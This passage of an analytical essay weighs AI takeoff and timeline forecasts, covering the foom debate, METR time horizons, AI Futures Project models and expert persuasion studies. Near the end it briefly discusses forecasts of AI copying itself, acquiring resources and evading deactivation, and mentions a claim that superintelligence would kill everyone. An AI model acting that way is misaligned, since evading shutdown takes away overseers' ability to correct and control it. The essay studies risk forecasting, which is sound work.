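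Christiano's point weakens the analogy considerably, since developers test their systems on a wide range of valuable tasks. It doesn't fully remove Yudkowsky's worry, because developers can only make improvements they know how to find, and a general ability might still depend on several parts that do little until they work together.

Past progress didn't settle the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano because they disagreed about what to measure. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, GPT-2 and GPT-3 roughly continued an existing trend. The researcher and blogger Gwern Branwen objected that people couldn't tell from the score, in advance, at what level a model would become useful. Yudkowsky thought this was typical, because after a surprise someone can usually find a measure that had changed smoothly all along. Christiano offered to predict revenue, jobs or any other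 measure Yudkowsky chose.

How large an advance looks depends on what it is compared with. Yudkowsky suggested that EfficientZero, a program reported to have learned Atari games from very little play, might refute Christiano's view if the report was true. But an estimate quoted later in the discussion was that the most efficient version of a two-year-old predecessor would have needed only about four times as much play. Christiano also pointed out that few people had worked on the problem in between. He explained AlphaGo in the same way, and expected fewer such jumps once far more money went into AI.

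Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano found it hard to turn their disagreement into bets because Yudkowsky also expected most trends to continue smoothly until shortly before the end. They eventually agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### AI that helps to build AI

The part of the debate that matters most for foom is whether AI's contribution to AI research can feed on itself.

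Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could go on accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Three quantities decide whether this loop can sustain itself:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have roughly tripled too, so the ratio of the two growth rates is about 1.
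- The gain in ability from better algorithms. The researchers measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points, so tripling it adds about 7.
- The boost that each extra point of ability gives to research productivity. This is the least certain of the three, so the researchers calculate how large it would have to be.

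If we call the boost x, the loop sustains itself when

1 × 6.5 × x > 1, or x > 0.154.

For AI progress to keep its pace without more people and chips, each extra point has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Tripling efficiency adds seven points, and the next tripling requires research to be roughly three times as productive. Seven gains of 15% come close to that. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual boost since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point. Seven gains of 9% would less than double productivity, so progress would slow down.

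The result is sensitive to the estimate of past progress in algorithms. The researchers use a threefold yearly gain but list others from 2.5-fold to tenfold. Keeping their remaining figures the same gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Boost needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
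| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a boost of 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. The researchers call their calibration very rough. They also say the boost has been rising lately, so such an acceleration remains possible in the near future.

Evidence for the size of the boost comes largely from people assessing their own work. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of roughly 4 times. Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, say its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months, which means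 it started at 1% or less.

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure activity or opinion more directly than discovery. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much about how to build better models. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence of their value in 2026, but it is a good reason not to accept self-reported speed-ups without checking them.

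A loop below the threshold can still matter. In a simplified version of the same model, where everything grows steadily, a boost of 9% per point gives a loop strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Growth in human effort and experimental computing would then eventually produce about

1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times as much growth in efficiency as it would without AI's help. A nuclear reactor below its critical point behaves in the same way, multiplying the neutrons that come from an outside source without running away. This is much closer to Christiano's picture, in which AI speeds up research by degrees, than to a project that does nothing remarkable until it explodes.

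The order of events also supports him. He argued that AI mediocre at improving AI would come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or even an hour. Coding assistants have been helping programmers since at least 2021, so the mediocre stage has already lasted years. Yudkowsky could say that today's systems aren't yet the kind he meant, and that the short gap will begin when one of them can do the whole job. That would reconcile his prediction with the evidence, but it would also make the prediction hard to test before it's too late.

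The model also reflects Hanson's argument that a good system needs many separate pieces. Suppose that training a system involves two necessary processes, each accounting for half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the cost of that one to nothing, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on improving the other. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of the work than others, and so expect spurts of growth. They cite company reports in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Whether the hard parts limit overall progress depends on how long they stay hard for AI.

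### The economy before a decisive lead

Hanson and Christiano expected machines to change the economy before any one project could dominate the world, while Yudkowsky thought growth might stay ordinary until an AI acted. In 2021 he said he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

So far AI's effect on total output has been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Output statistics probably miss some of the benefit, since users seem to value chatbots at considerably more than they pay for them.

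This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky, because the gradual view also allows for an early period in which the effects are too small to notice. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. At that pace, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would reach $810 billion after four years, still less than 1% of today's world output. This growth fits Christiano's expectation that AI would become a large business step by step. It also fits Hanson's point that a project that sells its work can pay for faster growth, although investors still provide much of the AI companies' money.

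AI research could also accelerate sharply while most of the economy changes little. This could happen if AI becomes superhuman at the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms but runs short of data for the broad ones that raise output, a distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw. That would vindicate Yudkowsky's doubts about using output to measure takeoff, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone the means to take over the world, which requires a wide range of practical abilities.

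Hanson has changed his position very little. In a 2024 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, he said he cares about the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and agreed that humans might still be better at some jobs in 2100. He also repeated that growth depends on inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading them usually matters more. Shapira objected that a single very large AI could spread a discovery through its own parts almost instantly. If so, discoveries would spread quickly within one project but still slowly between projects, which would give that project the advantage that foom requires. We can't determine the size of that advantage from past economic growth.

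Yudkowsky now relies less on self-improvement to explain fast gains, but he still expects a sudden and disastrous end. In a 2025 book with Nate Soares, he argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That claim is mainly about what such a system would do, so progress to date doesn't test it.

Nor has anyone been able to test whether ability jumps at some threshold of generality, as he believes it did in human evolution, or whether an economy run by machines would double every few months, as Hanson forecast. Christiano's claim could be tested sooner. If world output first doubled within a single year in 2031, his slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to begin by 2027. Unless growth rises very soon, anyone who expects transformative AI that early will probably have to give up either the date or Christiano's slow takeoff.

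## How much of an outlying timeline comes from data?

Forecasters often calculate the date in an AI timeline from inputs that can be of three kinds. Measurements record what has happened. Extrapolations assume that a measured trend will continue. Judgements are choices the forecaster makes because no data settle the matter. Sorting the inputs this way shows how much of an unusual forecast comes from data.

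Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project offer a good example of an early forecast because they publish their model and explain each revision. The late examples are Hanson's estimate of at least a century and the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI will change the economy over decades. People also often cite LeCun's argument against language models as a reason to expect a late date.

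### What goes into the AI Futures model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered that year plausible, though their own median forecasts were somewhat later. A technical appendix forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In December 2025 they replaced that forecast with a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers.

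Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on the automated coder because an AI that did all the coding would speed up research on its successors, though it wouldn't itself be AGI. To get from there to AGI, the model needs further assumptions about how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Kokotajlo trusts that part of the model less than the part about coding.

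The main inputs to the coding forecast, as of spring 2026, are these:

| Input | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task AI can do now | At least 16 hours at 50% success | Measurement |
| Past doubling time of that length | 89 to 196 days, depending on the period | Measurement |
| Doubling time from here on | 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Extrapolation |
| Whether doublings will get quicker | They will, in the median case | Judgement |
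| Task length an automated coder needs | One work-year at 80% success (Kokotajlo) | Judgement |
| How much AI will speed up research before then | Depends on the forecaster | Mostly judgement |

The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's values come from data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

### What METR measures

The measurements come from METR, which pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

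An AI with a two-hour time horizon can still fail at many tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR had put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI systems do worse on messier work. The people METR times are new to each task, so they work more like freelancers than like staff who know the project.

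METR has little good data on the longest tasks, where the forecast needs it most. The January 2026 version of its test suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other 26 times were estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated". In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The "16 hours" in the table is therefore a lower bound from a test that had become too easy.

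The past doubling time also depends on which years are counted and which tasks are used. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On the previous version of its task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

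### Counting the doublings

Suppose that an automated coder needs a 50% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of

2,000 ÷ 16 = 125,

which is about seven doublings, since 2⁷ is 128. At 89 days each they take 20 months, at four months each 28, and at 196 days each 45. The table repeats the calculation for a finish line of three work-years, and for the more demanding 80% horizon, which was about 3.1 hours at the start.

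| Start and finish | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 16 hours to one work-year | 7.0 | 20 months (Nov 2027) | 28 months (Jul 2028) | 45 months (Dec 2029) |
| 50% success, 16 hours to three work-years | 8.6 | 25 months (Apr 2028) | 34 months (Jan 2029) | 55 months (Oct 2030) |
| 80% success, 3.1 hours to one work-year | 9.3 | 27 months (Jun 2028) | 37 months (Apr 2029) | 60 months (Mar 2031) |
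| 80% success, 3.1 hours to three work-years | 10.9 | 32 months (Nov 2028) | 44 months (Nov 2029) | 70 months (Jan 2032) |

In this table, the doubling time matters most. Lengthening it from 89 to 196 days adds two to just over three years. Requiring 80% success adds 7 to 15 months, and tripling the target task length adds 5 to 10 months.

But the required horizon matters less here only because the table includes just two values for it, one year and three years. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need 100 years. The second figure is 1,200 times the first, or about ten more doublings. Those would take nearly three and a half years if each doubling took four months, and five and a half years if each took 196 days.

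No measurement establishes how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company could do without its programmers. METR could time people on much longer tasks and still not find out, because much of a programmer's job is working out what colleagues want or keeping a large old system running, and the tests mostly leave that out. The right length will be clear only after some company has an automated coder, if then.

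In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thinks AI must reach to replace programmers. He cut it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The cut may be justified, since a shorter horizon may be enough if a model is more useful than its measured horizon suggests. But Opus 4.6 had already affected the forecast as a new point on METR's trend, so he may be counting the same evidence twice.

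His revised figures, a work-year at 80% success and four months per doubling, give April 2029 in the table. His median for the automated coder was earlier, mid-2028, partly because he assumed that AI will speed up AI research and that the doublings will get quicker.

### A curve that reaches infinity

That second assumption was also in the original *AI 2027* model, and it drew the most detailed criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the model's code. Its forecasters had given a probability of about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, so the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed

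4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. As titotal pointed out, this happens wherever the curve starts. An AI that could initially manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond would still reach a horizon of more than a trillion years before the end of 2029.

Under such a curve, even very different finish lines give similar dates. Lifland had put the finish line at ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic had put it at six weeks, an 80-fold difference. From their starting horizon of 15 minutes, ordinary exponential growth at 4.5 months per doubling reaches Jurkovic's line in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. With doublings that shrink by 10% each time, the waits are 29 and 37 months. Two forecasters who disagreed greatly about what an automated programmer needs could therefore arrive at dates only eight months apart, because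 they shared an assumption about the curve. (These figures leave out the model's allowance for AI speeding up research, which makes all the dates earlier.)

The forecasters made this assumption mainly because very long tasks may not need many more skills than fairly long ones. Someone who can manage a year-long project can probably manage a two-year one, whereas moving from one-hour tasks to week-long ones may take new skills. titotal doubted this, particularly for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks. Neither side had data on AI systems doing work of that length.

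To show how weakly the existing data constrained forecasts, titotal drew six curves. Each fitted METR's eleven data points if one accepted a plausible reason for ignoring some of them. The predicted dates for superhuman coders ranged from under a year to about ten years away, and one curve flattened out before reaching that level.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the critique had found mistakes, and they paid titotal $500 for it. They accepted that a graph they had publicised did not represent typical runs of their model, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They still thought such growth was plausible, and that forecasters have to estimate important influences even without data on them. They also defended their model as the least bad available. Lifland conceded in the discussion that the model's many freely chosen values were a reason to distrust its forecasts.

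titotal seems right that the data could not pick out a curve. But this is a criticism of the model's precision, and it doesn't support a late date. Plain exponential growth is also a choice, and most of titotal's six curves still led to superhuman coders within ten years. titotal declined to offer a forecast of any kind.

The December 2025 model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor did. The AI Futures Project says that most of the change came from better modelling and less from new evidence. About two years of it came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that software progress never gets harder, and it contained a bug. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need as well as the labour.

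The new model keeps the assumption about the curve as an adjustable setting. When Kokotajlo switched it to plain exponential growth and left his other settings alone, the forecast date for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the date was 2030. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the same setting could move the date from 2028 to 2049. No other input in the table of components seems able to move it as much.

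Both forecasters also adjust the model's output. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found, and gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range around it.

### Other ways to set the finish line

Kokotajlo had long wanted to replace the time horizon with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Later in 2026 he and his colleagues added coding uplift to the model, assuming that the gain from AI (the uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

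This method makes the finish line less of a problem. If the automated coder needed an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the date would move by less than four months. The starting point becomes the main uncertainty, because estimates of how much AI helps now differ so much:

| Present uplift | Source of the figure | Time to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 months |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 months |
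| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months |
| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Estimates by staff at an AI company may well be too high. A large, careful trial could measure the true figure now, but nobody can yet measure what length of task would make programmers unnecessary. This approach is therefore an improvement on the time-horizon method, even with the wide range in the table.

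The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had been growing about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It again requires a guess about the endpoint, in this case how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that his time-horizon, uplift and revenue estimates all gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. But one person with a general sense of how close the milestone is could easily choose three sets of guesses that agree, and the team acknowledged that it might have leaned towards its existing views without noticing. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

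Kwa also tested the forecast by building a simpler model, with 8 adjustable values instead of the AI Futures model's 33. It leaves out time horizons and assumes that AI never fully automates AI research. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

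The early forecast therefore doesn't depend on the most questionable details of the AI Futures model, but it still depends on judgement. Kwa calls his own inputs "basically educated guesses", including his estimate that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks by January 2026. He also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did so little of this work before 2025. His conclusion also sets aside the possibility of some kind of wall, which people who expect AGI to come late generally think is likely.

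### Hanson's question to researchers

Hanson's estimate of at least a century came from a question he put to AI researchers he met. He asked those with about twenty years' experience how far their own subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. The typical answer was 5–10%, and most had noticed no acceleration. If 5% takes twenty years, the whole distance takes

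20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years,

and if 10% does, it takes 200. Since twenty of those years had already passed, human-level AI would have been 180 to 380 years away when Hanson wrote about this in 2012.

It was a sensible question, because it asked people about work they had watched closely instead of asking them to predict the future. But the answers aren't measurements like METR's. Nobody had a scale that marked human-level ability in, say, computer vision, so each researcher had to guess how much progress it would take in total in order to say what fraction had been made. The implied timeline depends heavily on that guess, since an answer of 20% would have implied a century in all and 2% a thousand years. The sample was also small and informal.

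The extrapolation assumes a constant rate of progress. If each twenty-year period instead brought twice as much progress as the one before, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the first period would reach 15% after forty years, 35% after sixty, 75% after eighty, and 100% before the hundredth year. Human-level AI would then arrive between 2072 and 2092 instead of around 2392. If the subfield had covered 10% in the first period, the date would fall between 2052 and 2072.

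Hanson had some reason to assume a constant rate of progress. Computers improved exponentially over the twenty years his researchers described, yet most of the researchers saw only steady progress. If computing kept growing at the same pace, progress might therefore have stayed steady too.

At his rates, though, a subfield would have moved only another 3.5–7% of the way by 2026. That looks much too low for language processing, where programs have gone from clumsy translation to holding conversations and writing working software. It may be closer for robots that handle unfamiliar objects. Hanson could say that human-level AI depends on the slowest subfields. That is reasonable if the milestone covers everything people do, but much less so if it covers only coding.

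METR's exponential trend is compatible with the assumption of steady progress if we count each doubling of task length as one step, because the trend then amounts to a fixed number of steps per year. Kokotajlo and Hanson could agree on that pace and still make forecasts centuries apart, because the number of steps remaining is a judgement in both forecasts. Kokotajlo puts it at about nine, and Hanson thinks it is much higher.

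### Capability and diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect methods to keep improving quickly, but their timescales are long because they think product development and adoption will take decades, as they did with electricity.

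The essay draws on several measurements, including the slow spread of electric motors through factories and a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they had used generative AI. The researchers estimated, however, that people used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When independent researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two thirds of the cases. Examples like this explain why hospitals, banks and courts introduce new software cautiously, and why good test scores aren't enough to show that a system is ready for use.

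Treating AI like electricity is a judgement, however. A factory owner needed a new building to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas a company can start using a new AI model the day it comes out. An AI that could do a large share of office work might also help firms reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation, the need for safety and slow learning within organisations would still limit the pace of adoption. That seems likely in medicine but is less obvious in software, where firms can test a program cheaply and undo mistakes. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

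The essay also answers a different question from Kokotajlo's. It gives no date for AGI, and an AI company could have an automated coder in 2028 even if most of the economy took until the 2050s to change. The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI research can speed up without waiting for the rest of the economy. An AI company makes its own tools and uses them the same week, so it avoids most of the usual delay in adopting new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI still has to learn a great deal from being used in the real world, where experiments are slow and mistakes can hurt people. If they are right, a laboratory full of automated programmers would soon run short of things to learn from. They have good evidence that past technologies spread slowly, but it is weak evidence about what happens inside a company that builds AI.

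### LeCun and the wrong route

LeCun has several arguments that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and the simplest is about errors. A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance.

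The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that models can't recover from errors, and models now often notice a failed test or a wrong step and go back to fix it. If a model repaired 99% of its errors, the effective error rate would fall to one in 100,000, and the 10,000-token answer would have a 90% chance of being correct. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes.

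LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, some 10¹⁴ bytes, as the largest language models get from all their training text. A child learns from this how objects behave, and a teenager can then learn to drive in about twenty hours. LeCun thinks that machines will need a "world model", a learned ability to predict what will happen next and to plan with those predictions, and that predicting words won't produce one. Although he has a rough measurement of the visual data, his claim that it is essential is a judgement, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent without it.

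LeCun made a testable prediction in a 2022 interview. He said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. By 2023 chatbots were answering questions like that correctly. This counted against his claim about what text contains, but less against his broader view, because describing what happens to an object on a table is much easier than getting a robot to clear the table.

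A better test would be whether a system built around a language model could learn an unfamiliar physical skill about as quickly as a person does, such as learning to drive with twenty hours of practice. Success would count heavily against his view, as would a system that carried out a long research project in a new field without human help. His view would gain support if the time horizon stopped growing even as companies kept spending more on computing.

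Any such test would work only if LeCun and his critics first agreed on what counts as a language model. Companies already train these systems on images and video, reward them for solving problems, and connect them to search engines and other software. If a future version reached human level, LeCun could say the additions were mainly responsible, while his critics could say it was still a language model.

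Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims that current methods have reached their limits, since AI has overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He takes two seriously, both close to LeCun's concerns: present systems need far more examples than people do, and they don't keep learning from experience after training. He isn't sure how much progress there has been on either, but he suspects that AI could automate most AI research without matching people in these respects, and then help find what is missing. Kokotajlo's early date could therefore hold even if LeCun is right that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, provided they are good enough to find the right one.

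## Do experts change their forecasts when they hear the other side?

Early and late AI forecasts rely heavily on judgement, so people who disagree might learn something by comparing their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this in two studies. In both, participants argued for weeks and finished nearly as far apart as they began. The studies mainly measured beliefs about the risk of an AI disaster, not dates for AGI, though the second also asked some questions about timing.

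### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 169 participants 59 questions about long-term risks. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, biological threats and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. In the third stage, the organisers merged the groups so that superforecasters and specialists could argue with each other and revise their forecasts. In the fourth, each team read another team's reasoning before a final revision.

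The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive reasoning, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments. But nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so direct rewards for accuracy could work only on the short-range questions.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that AI specialists and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament did not persuade each other much. The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Specialists were more worried than superforecasters about every cause of extinction the tournament covered, but the difference was largest for AI.

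The groups were much closer on what AI would do soon. Specialists expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, so both forecasts were too late. This five-year gap does little to explain why the groups' extinction forecasts differed eightfold.

Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant noticed team activity decline over the months. Another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underestimating AI.

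### Eight weeks of argument

The second study, in April and May 2023, was partly a response to these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study.

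The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse with no recovery, such as the human population staying below a million for a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum and in video calls, most of them moderated, where one sceptic and one concerned participant tried to summarise each other's position. The sceptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their forecasts moved like this:

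| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is hard to say that they moved in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could well have come from the discussions. The researchers had also chosen people for their extreme views, and such people tend to give somewhat less extreme answers when asked again, even without a debate. So even the five-point fall probably overstates the effect of the sceptics' arguments.

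Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the remaining gap: the groups hadn't engaged with each other properly, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about matters well beyond AI.

The study found little support for the idea that the two sides disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end, each side listed what it thought were the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted theories without real examples. The sceptics knew that the concerned group thought AI progress was fast and that alignment, getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, was hard.

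A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, pointed out that the concerned group's list opened with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and that the sceptics' version left this out. The omission matters because, if the claim is true, survival needs explaining rather than extinction. The researchers call their evidence against poor engagement "moderate" at the start of their report and "strong" at the end, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

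### What could change their minds by 2030?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast. If the two groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, the answer to a well-chosen crux would bring their forecasts closer together. Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030, and tested the most promising.

To rank them, the researchers calculated each question's "value of information", which is how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer. Suppose Marta gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 15.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, has to equal her present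 forecast:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

She will go up by 8 points or down by 4.3, so the average size of her move is

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 points.

The researchers used a logarithmic version of this calculation because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On their scale, the answer would give Marta about 2% of the information she would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. The questions that ranked highest for the concerned group scored about the same.

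An alarming event has little value of information if hardly anyone expects it. The sceptics would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the second much worse than the first, but they put the chance of that at about 0.25%. A very low forecast also limits how likely someone can think a large increase is. A person at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

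A question can be informative to both sides without reducing their disagreement, so the researchers also calculated how far each answer would narrow the gap. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. For the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

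| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The gap that the two should expect in 2030 is therefore

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

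or about one point less than now. That is a reduction of just under 5%, and the researchers' logarithmic measure puts it at 5.35%.

The reduction is small because the gap would shrink only if evaluators didn't find the abilities, and then only because Yael would become a little less worried. If they did find them, both would become more worried, but Yael's forecast would rise much further, so the gap would grow. More generally, if Blake and Yael both thought a single answer was likely to settle the matter, they would probably disagree less already. Several surprises together might narrow the gap more than any one of them, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations.

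Among the questions that would have an answer by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three out of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. On the study's measure, learning the answer to this question would be expected to widen the gap between these two participants by about 10%. Whether AI would speed up American economic growth to 4% a year, a common subject of public argument, made no difference to the median member of either group.

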